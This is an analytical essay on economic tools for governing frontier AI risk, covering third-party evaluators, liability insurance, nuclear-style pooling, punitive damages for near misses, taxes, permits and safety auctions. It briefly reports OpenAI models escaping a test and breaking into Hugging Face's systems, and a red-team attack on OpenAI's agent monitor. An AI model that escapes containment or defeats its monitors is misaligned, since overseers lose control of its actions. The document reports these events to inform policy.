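Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest. METR's staff are also more independent than the Boeing employees who certified aircraft for the FAA, because Anthropic's managers don't set their salaries. But a developer can still decline to invite an evaluator back. There are so few frontier developers that an evaluator that lost access to two or three could do little of this work, even with generous donors. A law could protect evaluators by guaranteeing access for a fixed term, or by letting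 a public body assign them.

Donations may also be too small to pay for evaluating the whole industry. If ten developers each needed a permanent team of six evaluators, at $500,000 a person per year, the teams would cost $30 million a year. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates* page, which would pay for those teams for a little over two years if METR spent the money on nothing else. A levy on developers, like the one that pays for inspecting American auditors, would cost them very little and give them no control over any evaluator's income.

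The greatest weakness is that neither arrangement sends the full findings to a public authority with power over the developer. Plants in Gujarat cut their pollution because a regulator would read their audits and could punish them. Anthropic's reasonable worry about helping its rivals justifies keeping evidence from the public, but not from a government office that can protect it. The FRONTIER Act would require IVOs to report to the government as well as to the developer.

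An AI evaluator's findings are harder to recheck than a pollution reading. The colleges in Gujarat could resample the same pipe with the same equipment. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could verify. METR also says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so two careful evaluators could disagree about it.

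Some of the work is easier to repeat. In October 2026 METR published the results of a three-week test in which one of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, attacked the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. A second team could attack the same system and compare results.

Rechecks would have to be more frequent than in Gujarat, because AI evaluators write few reports. If each report had a 20% chance of being rechecked, an auditor who filed ten false reports would have about an 11% chance of avoiding a recheck on all of them (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11), while an evaluator that filed two would have a 64% chance. For frontier models, somebody should probably recheck part of every assessment.

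AI evaluators also don't need a licence that a regulator could revoke. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR never meant to claim it had audited anything. METR does have a real incentive to protect its reputation, since donors support it for its credibility. Evaluators with commercial interests may need stricter rules. Apollo Research offers a monitoring product, Watcher, and an evaluator that hopes to sell software to a developer has a conflict of interest similar to the one Andersen had when it consulted for Enron. Anthropic's 2025 investment in Goodfire gave a competitor of OpenAI a stake in one of OpenAI's assessors.

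Banning evaluators from selling other services to a developer they are assessing would deal with the first problem, and disclosure of shareholdings would help with the second. Gujarat's pay scale offers a milder penalty for poor work than closing an evaluator down. An evaluator could lose part of its fee if a second team found a serious flaw it had missed. For that to work, someone other than the developer would first have to pay the fee.

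## Liability and insurance as a price on risk

A liability insurer agrees to cover damages that a court may order an AI developer to pay, and charges a higher premium the more dangerous the developer looks. The developer then pays for its risk every year, instead of only after an accident, when it may have no money left. Like an auditor, the insurer inspects clients that pay it, but it has a reason to be strict that an ordinary auditor lacks, because it loses its own money if it overlooks a danger and the client ends up owing damages.

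### How a premium can pay for safety work

The developer in the earlier example has $2 billion and could cause a $10 billion accident. Without insurance, it skips the $30 million of safety work that would halve the 1% yearly risk, because the work would save it only $10 million a year in expected damages.

Suppose the law makes the developer buy cover for the full $10 billion. The insurer expects to pay out $100 million a year if the developer skips the safety work and $50 million if it does the work. If the insurer can observe the work and charges exactly its expected loss, it will charge $50 million less when the work is done, so the developer spends the $30 million. The premium also corrects the decision to enter the business, because a project now has to earn $80 million a year to pay for the work and the premium, which is also what the project costs society.

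The law has to require developers to buy insurance. A developer that stays uninsured and skips the safety work expects to pay only $20 million a year in damages, so it would not choose to pay a $50 million premium.

Real premiums must also cover the insurer's costs, its profit and a return on the capital it keeps in reserve. If the insurer charged twice its expected loss, the discount for the safety work would double to $100 million. But the developer would then need to earn $130 million a year to break even, so it would give up a project that brought in $110 million, even though that project costs society only $80 million.

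Insurers set the price and conditions of cover, and they can make clients bear the first part of any loss or refuse to pay those that broke the terms. They may also want safety measures that no single client would buy. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) points out that a fireproof wall protects the neighbours too, so a company that insures the whole street has more reason to want the wall than its owner does.

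### How the incentive can fail

The result depends on how much insurance the developer has and what the insurer can see. The savings in the table are the fall in the premium plus the fall in the damages the developer expects to pay itself.

| Cover | Is the safety work visible to the insurer? | Yearly saving from the work | Does the developer spend $30m? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $10m | No |
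| $300m | Yes | $11.5m | No |
| $2bn | Yes | $20m | No |
| $4bn | Yes | $30m | Breaks even |
| $10bn | Yes | $50m | Yes |
| $10bn | No | $0 | No |

A low policy limit gives the developer and its insurer little financial reason to consider the full cost of a large accident. If a developer with $2 billion in assets and $2 billion of cover causes $10 billion in damage, it and its insurer can together lose only $4 billion, so neither has a financial reason to try to prevent the other $6 billion in losses.

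The last row of the table is a case of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. If the insurer can't see the work, it charges the same premium either way, and the developer gains nothing from being careful. The developer would even skip an equally effective precaution costing $5 million, which it would have taken without insurance. The insurer's information can be imperfect, because under full cover the work pays for itself as long as the insurer cuts the premium by at least 60% of the true fall in expected losses.

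Hidden information also causes adverse selection, in which the riskiest clients seek the most insurance. Suppose two developers, both rich enough to want $10 billion of cover, have annual accident risks of 0.5% and 1%. An insurer that can't tell them apart might charge each $75 million a year. The safer developer may decide this is too much and leave, and the insurer then has to charge the riskier one $100 million. Compulsory cover keeps both in the pool, but the safer developer still pays $25 million a year more than its expected losses.

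Insurers normally set prices using past claims, but there are almost none for AI catastrophes, and years without an accident are weak evidence of how likely one is. techUK's *Understanding AI Insurance and the role it plays in AI Assurance* (2025) suggests estimating the size of a loss from claims about similar human errors, such as a doctor's misdiagnosis. That seems sensible for ordinary mistakes, but it doesn't help with harms that no single professional could cause.

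Insurers sometimes overlook a risk. Before September 2001, American insurers typically covered terrorism under commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks that month cost them $32.5 billion, and many then excluded terrorism or raised their prices steeply. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that Chicago's O'Hare airport paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover.

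Insurance also depends on losses striking different clients at different times. Suppose 1,000 companies each buy a $10 million policy, and each has a 1% yearly chance of claiming the full amount. If their accidents are unrelated, the insurer expects ten claims a year, or $100 million, and will almost never face more than 20. If all the companies use one AI model that has a 1% yearly chance of failing everywhere at once, the expected annual loss is still $100 million, but the insurer owes $10 billion if the model fails. It has to hold capital against that loss or pay another insurer to share the risk.

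### The AI insurance market in 2026

Most companies with AI cover have it unintentionally, through general business policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. Insurers call this silent cover. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, put more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in this category. Since insurers haven't charged for that risk, the premium gives clients no reason to reduce it.

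The insurance industry had a large part in that report. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance, led the work. The co-authors include employees of the insurers QBE and Generali and the broker Aon, as well as researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI. The lead author, Cristian Trout, works for AIUC and wrote several of the other main papers on insuring frontier AI, mostly before joining the company.

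Large insurers are getting permission to exclude AI from standard policies. The think tank CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that more than 60 insurance groups filed for AI exclusions in 2026. By April, state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff could deprive a company of its cover merely by alleging that AI played a part. Some insurers may never use these exclusions; AIG has obtained permission but says it has no current plans to apply them.

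An exclusion makes a company bear its own losses, which may discourage reckless use, but it treats careful and careless companies alike. CSIS, whose report Fathom paid for, mainly fears that exclusions will slow the adoption of AI. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey consider such worries exaggerated, because insurers are already paying some AI claims under existing policies and a specialist market is likely to grow, as one did for cyberattacks.

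That specialist market is still small. Armilla AI offers up to $25 million of cover per client and AIUC up to $50 million. Since 2018 the German insurer Munich Re has sold policies that pay out if an AI system misses an accuracy target agreed with the client. Armilla sells its policies on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's of London, so although it assesses the client, it presumably bears little of the loss itself. This weakens the main advantage insurers have over other inspectors.

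AIUC comes closest to linking premiums to safer conduct. Its cover depends on certification against AIUC-1, a safety and reliability standard for AI agents, and outside testers repeat their evaluations every quarter. The voice company ElevenLabs is a client. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout and AIUC founders Dattani and Kvist, argues that small AI vendors need insurance to win contracts from businesses, and so must adopt the safeguards that insurers demand. This could plausibly reduce harms that worry business customers, but it does little to prevent harms to strangers unless the vendor would be liable for them.

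Frontier developers have very little outside insurance compared with what they might owe. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, which would pay for 3% of the cost of the $10 billion accident. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Both have reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. A captive sets money aside but adds no independent inspector, because the parent still bears the loss and controls the insurer.

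Even developers' existing insurance would probably not cover a catastrophe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* says existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. It also estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover in total. Alphabet and Microsoft could pay that much themselves, and Anthropic, which FutureSearch valued at around $1.1 trillion this year, could probably raise it. For these companies, insurance would add little to the amount of money at stake. It would mainly help by giving an outsider a financial reason to look for danger.

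### Do insurers make their clients safer?

In 2012 the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers often do a regulator's work. An insurer has to measure a danger and decide which precautions are worthwhile, and after a loss it investigates what went wrong. It may also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter laws. Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that insurers often fail to control moral hazard. Competing insurers underprice risks to win business. If an insurer pays to discover a better precaution, a rival may offer the newly safer client a lower premium.

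A liability insurer can also reduce claims without reducing harm, by teaching clients to comply superficially or hide evidence instead of preventing accidents. Under negligence law, courts tend to judge a company against the usual practice of its industry, so an insurer that covers the whole industry may prefer that practice to stay undemanding. Strict liability removes this incentive because following the usual practice is no defence. Proposals for AI insurance therefore work better with strict liability than with the negligence rule that usually applies to developers.

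The history of steam boiler insurance supports Ben-Shahar and Logue's position. In April 1865, the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi, killing more than 1,100 people. The following year, businessmen and engineers founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. The company inspected boilers before insuring them and regularly afterward, and it spent much of its premium income on these inspections. It also published specifications for safer boilers.

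The law followed insurers' practice. After a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in 1905, the state adopted detailed boiler rules, and mechanical engineers then wrote a national code. Many states still accept inspections by insurers' qualified engineers. Insurers were only partly responsible for making boilers safer, because better steel and compulsory codes also helped.

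Boilers were well suited to insurance. Many owners bought it voluntarily because they wanted to protect their own factories. Inspectors could find corrosion or a faulty valve, insurers could learn from thousands of similar boilers, and one explosion did not cause others. A frontier model has almost none of these features, although testers can attack it repeatedly without destroying it.

Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White found firmer evidence in a study of leaking fuel tanks. They looked at what happened when Michigan ended a public fund that paid to clean up leaks, leaving owners to buy private insurance. Insurers charged more for riskier tanks, and the frequency of costly leaks fell by more than 20%. This supports pricing by risk over a fund that treats everyone alike. But insurers had enough leaks to learn from, and they could easily check the features that made a tank risky,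 such as its age.

Cyber insurance is closer to AI, and its record is worse. A 2025 study by Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, summarised by CSIS, found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover more than on their clients' security. They set shallow requirements, enforced them inconsistently, and routinely reimbursed ransoms, which arguably financed further attacks. Trout concedes that after a breach, insurers have sometimes supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the client, since written findings could become evidence of negligence. The client then learns less about how to prevent the next attack.

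Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan clients' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire, and they have agreed to require certain safeguards, such as two-factor login. The business is also profitable. In 2017, insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premium income in claims, even though the NotPetya attack cost them about $3 billion. Insurers can therefore set a sensible average price and limit what they cover, but this figure doesn't show that their clients became harder to attack. Neither Trout nor the sceptics rely on a trial like the one in Gujarat, which compared similar plants under different incentives.

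An average price still has some use if premiums rise with the scale of a company's operations. The company then has a reason to do less of a dangerous activity, even if taking more care would not lower its premium. For frontier AI, that might mean releasing a model less widely or more slowly.

### How nuclear power shares the bill

Nuclear power is the main precedent for insuring a catastrophe. In the 1950s no American insurer would cover a power reactor at a price the utilities could pay. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which it has since extended to 2065. The act requires operators to carry insurance and channels liability to them, so victims do not have to work out which supplier was at fault.

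Each reactor site must have about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country must pay a retrospective premium, which falls due only after the accident. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues put this second layer at about $13 billion. Since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2023 inflation adjustment, the maximum premium has been about $158 million per reactor for each accident, payable at up to about $25 million a year. With roughly 95 reactors, the second layer comes to about $15 billion.

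The act caps liability at the sum of the two layers, about $15.5 billion. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that this ties the cap to the insurance the industry can obtain rather than to the damage an accident could do. For damage above the cap, Congress has undertaken to decide how to compensate victims, which makes the government the insurer of last resort without committing it to a specific amount. European arrangements under the Paris Convention have a similar structure but are smaller. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) reports that they combine at least €700 million of private insurance with €500 million from the national government and €300 million jointly from the member states.

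No accident has severely tested the American system. Insurers paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, well within the private layer. The owner of the Fukushima plant in Japan has paid out more than ¥10 trillion, roughly $70 billion, with government financial help. The two American layers would cover less than a quarter of that amount.

Nuclear insurers seem to have judged the risk of accidents well. According to a 1981 study, their premiums implied that they expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of reactor operation, while the latest government study at the time had estimated once in 20,000. When regulators reviewed the actual accidents in 1992, the insurers' figure proved more accurate. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool that provides the private liability cover, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds a surcharge for poor results. Its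 ratings correlate with those of the federal regulator. This is encouraging evidence that insurers can price the risk of a rare accident with few past losses, although the pool has to pay only the first half-billion dollars.

The second layer works mainly through peer pressure. If one reactor caused a $10 billion accident, each reactor's owner would owe about $100 million, however well it had run its own plant, so owners have a reason to watch one another. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the utilities, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes a case in which a utility did not heed the institute's warnings. The institute sent them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief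 operating officer then lost their jobs.

American utilities were mostly local monopolies, so they could share safety information without helping a rival, whereas frontier developers compete directly and guard their methods closely. The institute could also threaten to involve a regulator with the power to close a plant, and developers face no permanent regulator of that kind.

### Weil's damages for near misses

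Insurance can make developers pay in advance only for harms that someone could afford to compensate. To make them pay in advance for larger harms, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that courts award punitive damages, on top of compensation, for smaller harms that reveal a risk of catastrophe. Weil would also impose strict liability for some AI harms and require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities.

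Suppose a model has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe for which no court could collect damages. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. If the same weakness has a 20% yearly chance of causing a small accident, courts could charge the developer the full expected cost by adding $5 billion to the damages for each small accident. In general,

punitive damages = (chance of catastrophe × harm) / chance of the smaller accident

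In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and spent several days inside its systems. This is the kind of event Weil has in mind. The direct damage seems to have been slight, so an ordinary lawsuit might recover only the cost of the clean-up, but Weil's rule would let a court consider what the same loss of control could have done in a more dangerous setting.

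The proposal's main weakness is that the formula requires larger punitive damages the less likely the smaller accident is. If that accident has only a 1% yearly chance, the damages have to be $100 billion, which most developers could not pay. In comments on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of the paper, Weil accepts that the framework works poorly if decision-makers expect few warning shots. A developer might also eliminate the small accidents without reducing the danger of a large one. Weil would therefore award the extra damages only to the extent that the best precaution against the small accident would also have reduced the catastrophic risk, but a jury would find that extent very hard to judge.

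Existing law is a further obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and have never based them on a disaster that did not happen. The Supreme Court has said that the Constitution rarely allows punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation, and a $5 billion award for a $10 million accident would be 500 times the compensation. Weil thinks legislation is the more likely route, but a statute could not remove the constitutional limit. Some states, including California and New York, forbid insurers from paying punitive damages, so compulsory insurance might not cover them.

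*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) offers a strong reply to those who want liability only as a gap-filler, arguing that liability directly addresses the main problem, the externality. But it does so only if developers expect to pay, and for the worst harms Weil's framework requires either frequent near misses or very rich defendants.

### Trout's compulsory cover

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government charge developers directly, with a fee for each training run. The fee would apply to every developer above a threshold of training compute, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. In return, the government would insure against disasters too large for private companies to cover. A fee that reflected the risk would reward precautions before a near miss occurred.

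American reactor owners once paid a similar fee for government protection. The government based the fee on a plant's maximum power output, so an owner could reduce it only by building a smaller plant. To avoid this problem, Trout would base the fee on a regular survey of experts, including the developers.

The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. If 30% of experts choose "1% a year" when the group predicted that 20% would, that answer earns a positive score based on log(0.30/0.20). An expert who expects most of the others to answer honestly then does best by answering honestly too. Because a developer would gain from understating its own risk, the government could ignore that developer's answers when setting the developer's fee.

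This method might work well for collecting private opinions, but it can't test whether they are correct. If most experts share a blind spot, the fee will be wrong, and there is no record of past catastrophes to reveal the error. Insurance against a disaster that nobody survives could never pay anyone, as Trout recognises, so in that case the fee is a tax on risk.

Trout would use some of the money to match developers' contributions to safety research. Under the matching formula, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. Four developers that each gave $1 million would produce $16 million in total funding, while a single developer that gave $4 million would get no match. The formula favors research that several rivals find useful, which each would otherwise leave the others to fund.

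*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes a narrower requirement for disasters that insurers could cover. The few companies at the frontier would need at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, from a financially strong insurer and not from a captive (an insurer owned by the company it covers). Trout hopes the companies would form a mutual insurer. If they did not, Trout would have the government force insurers to create a joint pool, like the one for nuclear reactors.

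In the running example, a fairly priced $2 billion policy would not give the developer enough reason to do the safety work. But insurers told Trout that they might charge 6% to 10% of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and Trout doubts that they would offer much more than $500 million without intervention. At those rates, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, although the insurer's expected loss is only $20 million. If the safety work halved the premium, it would save at least $60 million a year and easily pay for itself. But such a high price mostly reflects how little the insurer knows, and the insurer might not lower it for work whose value it cannot judge.

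Trout's ban on captive insurers matters because a subsidiary would do nothing to correct its parent's optimism. A mutual would be more independent but would have perhaps half a dozen members, any of which could threaten to leave if the law allowed it. Compulsory membership and published safety conditions would weaken that threat.

### Catastrophe bonds and a federal backstop

A catastrophe bond raises the money for claims before any disaster happens. Investors might put $500 million into a trust and receive more interest than a safe bond pays. If the specified disaster happens, the trust uses their money to pay claims. If investors accept an extra 5% a year, they presumably think the yearly chance of losing everything is below 5%. The rate might therefore show how risky outsiders think a developer is, and fall when its safeguards improve.

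Investors know much less than developers do, however, so somebody would still have to inspect the model before investors could price the bond sensibly. The trust must also hold the full amount from the start, so $10 billion of cover ties up $10 billion. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues estimate that such bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market, though they might add some capacity for AI.

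The contract would also need to define the disaster precisely. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck spent years in a dispute over about $1.4 billion with insurers that considered the attack an act of war, and settled in January 2024. A dispute over whether an AI model caused a blackout or only helped the people who caused it could take even longer.

For the largest losses, CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop based on the Price-Anderson scheme for nuclear accidents, with private insurance paying first, then an industry pool, then the government. It prefers this to Congress's 2002 terrorism insurance programme, which Trout, Koyejo and colleagues describe as a subsidy that seems to have caused moral hazard. CSIS acknowledges that a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies, whereas a reactor accident happens in one known place.

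The small number of developers is a problem too. Raising $15 billion from six developers would require $2.5 billion from each, compared with $158 million per reactor. The $2 billion developer in the example would go bankrupt because of another developer's accident. Contributions could vary with each developer's size or computing use, but then two or three companies would be insuring almost the whole industry.

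Trout, Koyejo and colleagues suggest that the government could demand security measures and premiums in return for providing a backstop. It could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Private evaluators could not produce these scores, which would let an insurer charge a careless developer more for a danger it would otherwise exclude.

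## Taxes, tradable permits and auctions

Trout's proposed fee for each training run is close to a corrective tax, which charges a company for the harm its activity does to other people. If each unit of an activity does $3 million of harm to others, a $3 million tax per unit stops a company from producing any unit that is worth less to it than the harm. The company owes the tax whether or not an accident happens, so the incentive doesn't depend on victims suing or on the company being able to pay for a disaster. But the government has to estimate the harm per unit in advance.

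Alternatively, the government can cap the total amount of the activity and issue tradable permits, each allowing its holder to produce one unit. Companies then set the permit price by trading. Taxes and permit auctions both raise money. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) points out that AI taxes could also pay for regulators and compensate people who bear an unfair share of the costs.

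### Choosing between a price and a cap

Suppose developers A and B each produce 10 units of a harmful activity and the government sets a cap of 12, so together they have to cut eight units. A can cut for $1 million a unit and B for $4 million. If each cuts four, the total cost is $20 million. If the government instead gives each developer six permits and lets them trade, A makes all eight cuts for $8 million and sells B four permits. At $2.5 million a permit, B pays $10 million instead of spending $16 million on its own cuts, and A earns $2 million more than it spends. The government doesn't need to know either developer's costs to achieve this saving.

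With a tax, the total depends on the rate. At $2 million a unit, developer A would cut all ten of its units, because each cut costs less than the tax, and the total would fall to 10. At $900,000 a unit, neither developer would cut anything, and the total would stay at 20.

The economist Martin Weitzman worked out in 1974 when this uncertainty matters enough to prefer a cap. The rule is

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

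Δ is the expected advantage to society of a tax over a cap, so a negative value favours the cap. σ² is the variance of the government's error in estimating the marginal cost, which is the cost of one more cut. C″ is how fast that marginal cost rises as companies cut more, and is positive. B″ is how fast the marginal benefit changes as companies cut more, and is negative because each further cut usually prevents less harm.

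*Price vs Quantity* (Bourany, 2023) derives the rule by treating both marginal curves as straight lines near the planned amount of cutting. If cutting costs α more per unit than the government expected, companies that face a tax cut α/C″ fewer units than planned. Companies therefore cut more when cutting is cheap and less when it is expensive, which is worth σ²/C″ on average. Missing the planned amount causes an average loss of σ²(C″ − B″)/(2C″²), and subtracting that loss from the gain gives Δ.

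Suppose C″ is 2 and σ² is 4, with money in millions of dollars, so that a tax typically misses the planned amount by one unit. The tax is better by $0.75 million if B″ is −0.5, and the cap is better by $4 million if B″ is −10. The rule omits uncertainty about the size of the harm because it affects a tax and a cap equally unless it is correlated with uncertainty about costs.

Harm that rises steeply past a threshold makes B″ strongly negative. If 12 units are harmless and the thirteenth causes a $100 billion disaster, a tax that allows one unit too many leads to the disaster, whereas a cap that is one unit too strict wastes a few million dollars. This assumes that the government knows roughly where the threshold is. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 10 and 20 units, each extra unit in that range adds ten percentage points to the chance of disaster. Expected harm then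 rises at a constant rate, and the rule favours a tax. But the right tax would be $10 billion a unit, which few companies would pay, so in practice it would work much like a ban.

Weitzman (2019) finds in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* that the same comparison of slopes applies to each country when pollution crosses borders, provided the uncertainties in different countries are independent. That condition looks doubtful for AI, because a better training method soon changes costs in every country.

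### The sulphur and carbon markets

The best-known permit market began in 1995, when the United States capped sulphur dioxide from coal-burning power plants to reduce acid rain. Plants had to measure their emissions continuously, and a company without enough permits owed a penalty of $2,000 for each excess ton, adjusted for inflation. The cap applied to the dirtiest plants first and to nearly all large ones from 2000. Power plants' emissions fell from about 16 million tons in 1990 to 10 million in 2002 and 5 million in 2010, although later pollution rules caused much of the final drop.

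Trading saved less than economists expected. In 2000, Curtis Carlson and colleagues estimated that it could eventually save $700 million to $800 million a year compared with a uniform limit on emission rates. In 2018, Ron Chan and colleagues put the saving for 2002 at only about $200 million. Many plants had switched to low-sulphur coal from Wyoming, which became cheap to transport after Congress deregulated the railways. Many would have switched under a uniform limit too.

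Changes in the law eventually destroyed the market. Permits sold for more than $1,500 a ton in late 2005, when companies expected a stricter federal rule. A court ruled against that rule in 2008. The rule that replaced it restricted trading between states and did not let companies use the old permits, which sold for less than $1 in 2012.

The European Union opened its carbon market in 2005 for power plants and heavy industry. Governments had little reliable data on past emissions and gave away too many permits. When the first audited figures showed the surplus in April 2006, the price fell from about €30 to less than half that within weeks. Companies could not save these permits for the next trading period, so the permits were almost worthless by the end of 2007. In the second period a recession reduced emissions while the cap stayed fixed, and the price dropped below €5 in 2013. Since 2019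 a reserve has automatically withdrawn surplus permits, and the price briefly passed €100 in 2023.

Emissions from the covered plants had roughly halved by 2024, but subsidies for wind and solar power contributed a great deal to the fall. Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin estimated that the market itself prevented about 1.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2008 and 2016, or 3.8% of the EU's total emissions over the period. The effect was modest, but it occurred even though permits were cheap, perhaps because companies expected the cap to tighten.

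### What a government could tax or cap in AI

Most recent proposals for AI taxes and permits have aims other than preventing a catastrophe. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, favour a token tax, mainly to protect tax revenue as AI replaces workers. The tax would be a surcharge on the small pieces of text that a model processes for its customers. The government would collect it where customers buy the service, so a developer couldn't avoid it by moving its data centres abroad. Auditors would first check token counts from outside and could eventually inspect the developer's own systems.

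*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) aims to make AI more efficient, and also considers taxes on electricity, carbon emissions and computing operations. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) discusses a scenario in which countries cap their total production of computing hardware and robots. Governments would auction permits to build them, let companies trade the permits, and pay the revenue to citizens as a dividend. Because companies would pay before building anything, evasion would be harder than under a tax on existing machines.

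A tax or cap on computing gives developers a reason to get more from each operation. That is desirable if the policy is meant to reduce electricity use, but it can be harmful if the policy is meant to limit what models can do. Suppose a tax doubles the price of computing and a developer responds with a method that needs half as many operations. The developer pays the same as before for an equally dangerous model, and anyone who copies the method can build one more cheaply.

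The tax rate is also very hard to set, because the tax should be proportional to expected harm, and competent assessors might disagree by a factor of 100 about the chance of a catastrophe.

The table compares the main quantities that a government might tax or cap.

| Quantity | How well can inspectors measure it? | How closely does it track catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Fairly well, from hardware records | Loosely, and less so as methods improve |
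| Chips or electricity | Well, at large data centres | Loosely, since the same chips run harmless services |
| Tokens sold | Fairly well, from sales and server logs | Poorly, since it misses the developer's internal use |
| Text-prediction loss | Well with access to the model, but developers can distort it | Moderately, since it misses later training |
| Escapes and security breaches | Only if companies detect and report them | Closely for some risks, but there are few events |

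A safety deposit could put a price on the events in the last row. A developer would deposit money with the government before release, lose part of it after a specified failure, and eventually get the rest back. American coal companies must similarly guarantee that they will restore the land they mine. Some states accepted a company's own promise in place of money, and several large companies that had relied on this went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. An AI deposit should therefore be in cash or backed by a bank's guarantee.

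If a developer would forfeit a $1 billion deposit after a serious breach, and the yearly chance of one is 10%, a precaution that halves the chance is worth $50 million a year to the developer. Like the deposit, Weil's punitive damages would penalise near misses, but the developer pays the deposit beforehand and can't spend that money in the meantime. However, the deposit also gives the developer a strong reason to hide a breach, because reporting it would mean losing $1 billion.

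### An auction that rewards extra safety

A cap or minimum standard gives a company no reason to do better than the law requires. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes a contest to address this. The regulator announces a minimum safety score, a submission deadline and a prize, such as a tax credit or a faster review. Each developer decides how much to spend on safety and submits its model. The regulator rejects models below the minimum and pairs the others at random. Both models in a pair may go on sale, but only the developer of the higher-scoring model wins the prize.

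Economists call this an all-pay auction, because losers can't recover what they spent. Under a simple minimum standard, a developer would spend exactly p, the cost of meeting it. In the auction, a developer that values the prize at v does best by spending

b = p + vF(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z) dz

where F(z) is the share of developers that value the prize at z or less. Suppose the minimum costs $30 million to meet and developers' values for the prize are spread evenly from zero to $50 million. A developer that values it at $40 million would spend $46 million. The extra $16 million gives it an 80% chance of winning, worth $32 million.

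Bornstein and colleagues calculate that the auction would raise participation by up to about 15% and safety spending by up to about 20%, compared with a minimum standard alone. In their 100,000 simulated contests, developers that departed from the formula did worse. These numbers depend on assumed distributions of developers' values, and nobody has tried the auction on real companies.

The comparison also makes the auction look better than it is, because the minimum standard comes without a prize. If the regulator gave half the prize to every developer that met the minimum, the developer in the example would gain $20 million, compared with an expected $16 million from the auction. A plain subsidy would therefore probably attract at least as many developers, though it would give them no reason to exceed the minimum.

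The auction depends on a single score that rises as developers spend more. Bornstein and colleagues support this assumption with a study of image recognition, in which a measure of unfairness fell from 22.55 to 9.38 as they raised the minority group's share of the training data from 5% to 50%. No comparable score exists for catastrophic risk, and a prize would encourage developers to improve whatever the regulator measured. A contest would also give developers a reason to keep safety research to themselves. With only a handful of developers at the frontier, they might agree to spend no more than the minimum.

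### The dispute over a speed limit for AI

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limiting capability itself. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its usual form is log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. Lower scores mean better predictions. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would score about 0.69.

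Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative abilities at scores of roughly 0.68 to 0.7. Under the proposal, developers would agree not to cross a common limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for reading models' written reasoning. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. At the recent rate, OpenAI would pass through Pachocki's range in less than seven weeks, so developers would have to agree on a limit quickly.

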